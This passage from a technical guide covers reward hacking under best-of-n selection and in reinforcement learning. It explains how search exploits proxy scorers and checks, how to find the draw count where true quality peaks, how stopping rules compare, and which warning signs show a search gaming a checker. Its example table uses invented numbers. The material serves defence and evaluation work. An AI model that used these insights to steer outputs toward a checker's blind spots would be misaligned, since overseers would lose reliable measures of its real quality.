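Developers may not be able to adapt a search to every check. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports results only from searches adapted to the defence being tested, and names the one defence it could not test this way within its budget. Shi and colleagues found that small changes to an attack defeated many defences that had done well on a fixed test set. A developer who can run only a fixed test should present the result as an upper limit on protection.

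### Stopping at the peak

An adaptive test at one search strength does not show what happens at another. The developer should therefore raise the strength in steps and measure the true objective at each one, as in the experiments with a trusted reward model, where quality rose and then fell. The search must not use this measure. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they could not have seen the gap they found if they had selected and judged programs with the same tests.

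Suppose a panel rates 100 council notices at each of six best-of-n settings, with all the constraints applied (the numbers are invented).

| Draws | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Readers' rating | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 3.9 |

The rating peaks at 16 draws. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, each average has a standard error of 0.15, so the panel cannot distinguish 16 draws from 64. Sixteen is the better choice because it takes less compute and leaves less room for exploits the panel missed. The developer should then rate new notices at that setting, because picking the highest of several noisy averages tends to overstate quality. If all six settings were equally good, the highest-rated one would still appear about 0.19 points better than it was.

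Under best-of-n, true quality can fall and then recover as the number of draws increases, so a developer who stops at the first clear decline may miss a higher value later. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the peak of this curve the *hacking threshold* and state that the curve has at most one turning point, whatever the true reward. Direct calculation gives exceptions. If quality at proxy percentile u is 1 + u − 2u³⁰ + 3u¹⁰⁰⁰, expected quality peaks at 3 draws, falls until about 130 and passes its earlier peak after a little over 1,000. The curve cannot recover in this way if quality rises and then falls only once as the proxy score increases, which is plausible for many proxies but worth checking.

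This method for finding the peak needs texts that have both proxy and true scores. These can be ordinary samples from the reference model, because the developer can weight each rating by the best-of-n factor given earlier, n·uⁿ⁻¹. This saves many ratings when n is small, but as n grows, a few texts carry most of the weight, and the developer has to rate actual best-of-n winners instead. With 1,000 rated samples, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from rating 190 winners directly at n = 10, 20 at n = 100 and 2 at n = 1,000.

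Extrapolating from weak search to strong search is also unsafe. Dorner and colleagues prove that two checks can give the same accuracy up to a certain amount of computation and then diverge, one towards perfect accuracy and the other towards zero. Results under strong search depend on how the check ranks its very highest-scoring texts, but that ranking hardly affects results under weak search.

Monitoring the training loss in reinforcement learning takes fewer resources than rating every stage, but it was a poor guide to when to stop training in *EvalStop* (2026), which compared several stopping rules. A rule that stopped runs when the loss levelled off stopped only 38.3% of those in which the model was exploiting the reward. It also stopped 24.7% of healthy runs, because the loss levels off at a similar point in both. A rule based on a separate evaluation stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs,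 and the model was exploiting the reward in 98.3% of the runs it stopped. Stopping every run at a fixed point saved the most computation but cut short 64.5% of healthy runs.

The best stopping point also depends on how much harm a bad text does. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each faulty one that passed. The best number of attempts was often below 10, and sometimes zero, even when computation was free. The figures from Rao and colleagues show how further attempts can do more harm than good. If a good answer is worth 1 and a bad one −2, an answer accepted within two attempts has an average value of 0.72 − 2 × 0.28, or 0.16. The average falls to −0.05 for answers accepted on the third or fourth attempt and to −0.47 for later ones, so the program should give up after two attempts.

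Choosing a candidate at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, may allow more draws than always taking the top scorer. Khalaf and colleagues found that tuning the degree of randomness reduced reward hacking. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested the idea on models that control robots and found a modest benefit. With 75 candidates, no single degree of randomness was best for both safety and task completion under every type of error in the scores.

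### Signs of failure

Some problems show up in the accepted texts before ratings fall. For example, if 2% of past council notices have a perplexity between 40 and 45, but 30% of the accepted summaries do, the search is probably pushing perplexity towards the upper limit of 45. A developer can monitor this without collecting new ratings. The table lists the main signs.

| Sign | Probable cause | What to change |
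|---|---|---|
| Many accepted texts lie just inside a limit | The search gains proxy score by moving towards the limit | Reset the limit using rated texts from the search, or add a different kind of check |
| Ratings fall while perplexity, grammar and similarity stay normal | The proxy is wrong about natural text | Weaken the search or repair the proxy; a tighter plausibility limit will not help |
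| Accepted texts become very short or much alike | Short or repetitive text breaks fewer rules | Add requirements on content and variety |
| An unused checker of the same property disagrees more and more with the one in the search | The search exploits errors in the checker it uses | Replace that checker, and keep the other for final acceptance |
| Many good texts fail | The limit is too strict, or its calibration texts were of another kind | Recalibrate on texts of the right kind and length |
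| Removing a rule changes nothing | The rule overlaps with another or misses its target | Try it on texts with known faults before dropping it |
| Some prompts need many attempts before anything passes | The model rarely writes good text for those prompts | Limit the attempts and pass the prompt to a person |
| An adapted search succeeds much more often than an unprepared one | The check worked only because the search ignored it | Keep the check out of the search loop, or check against the source instead |
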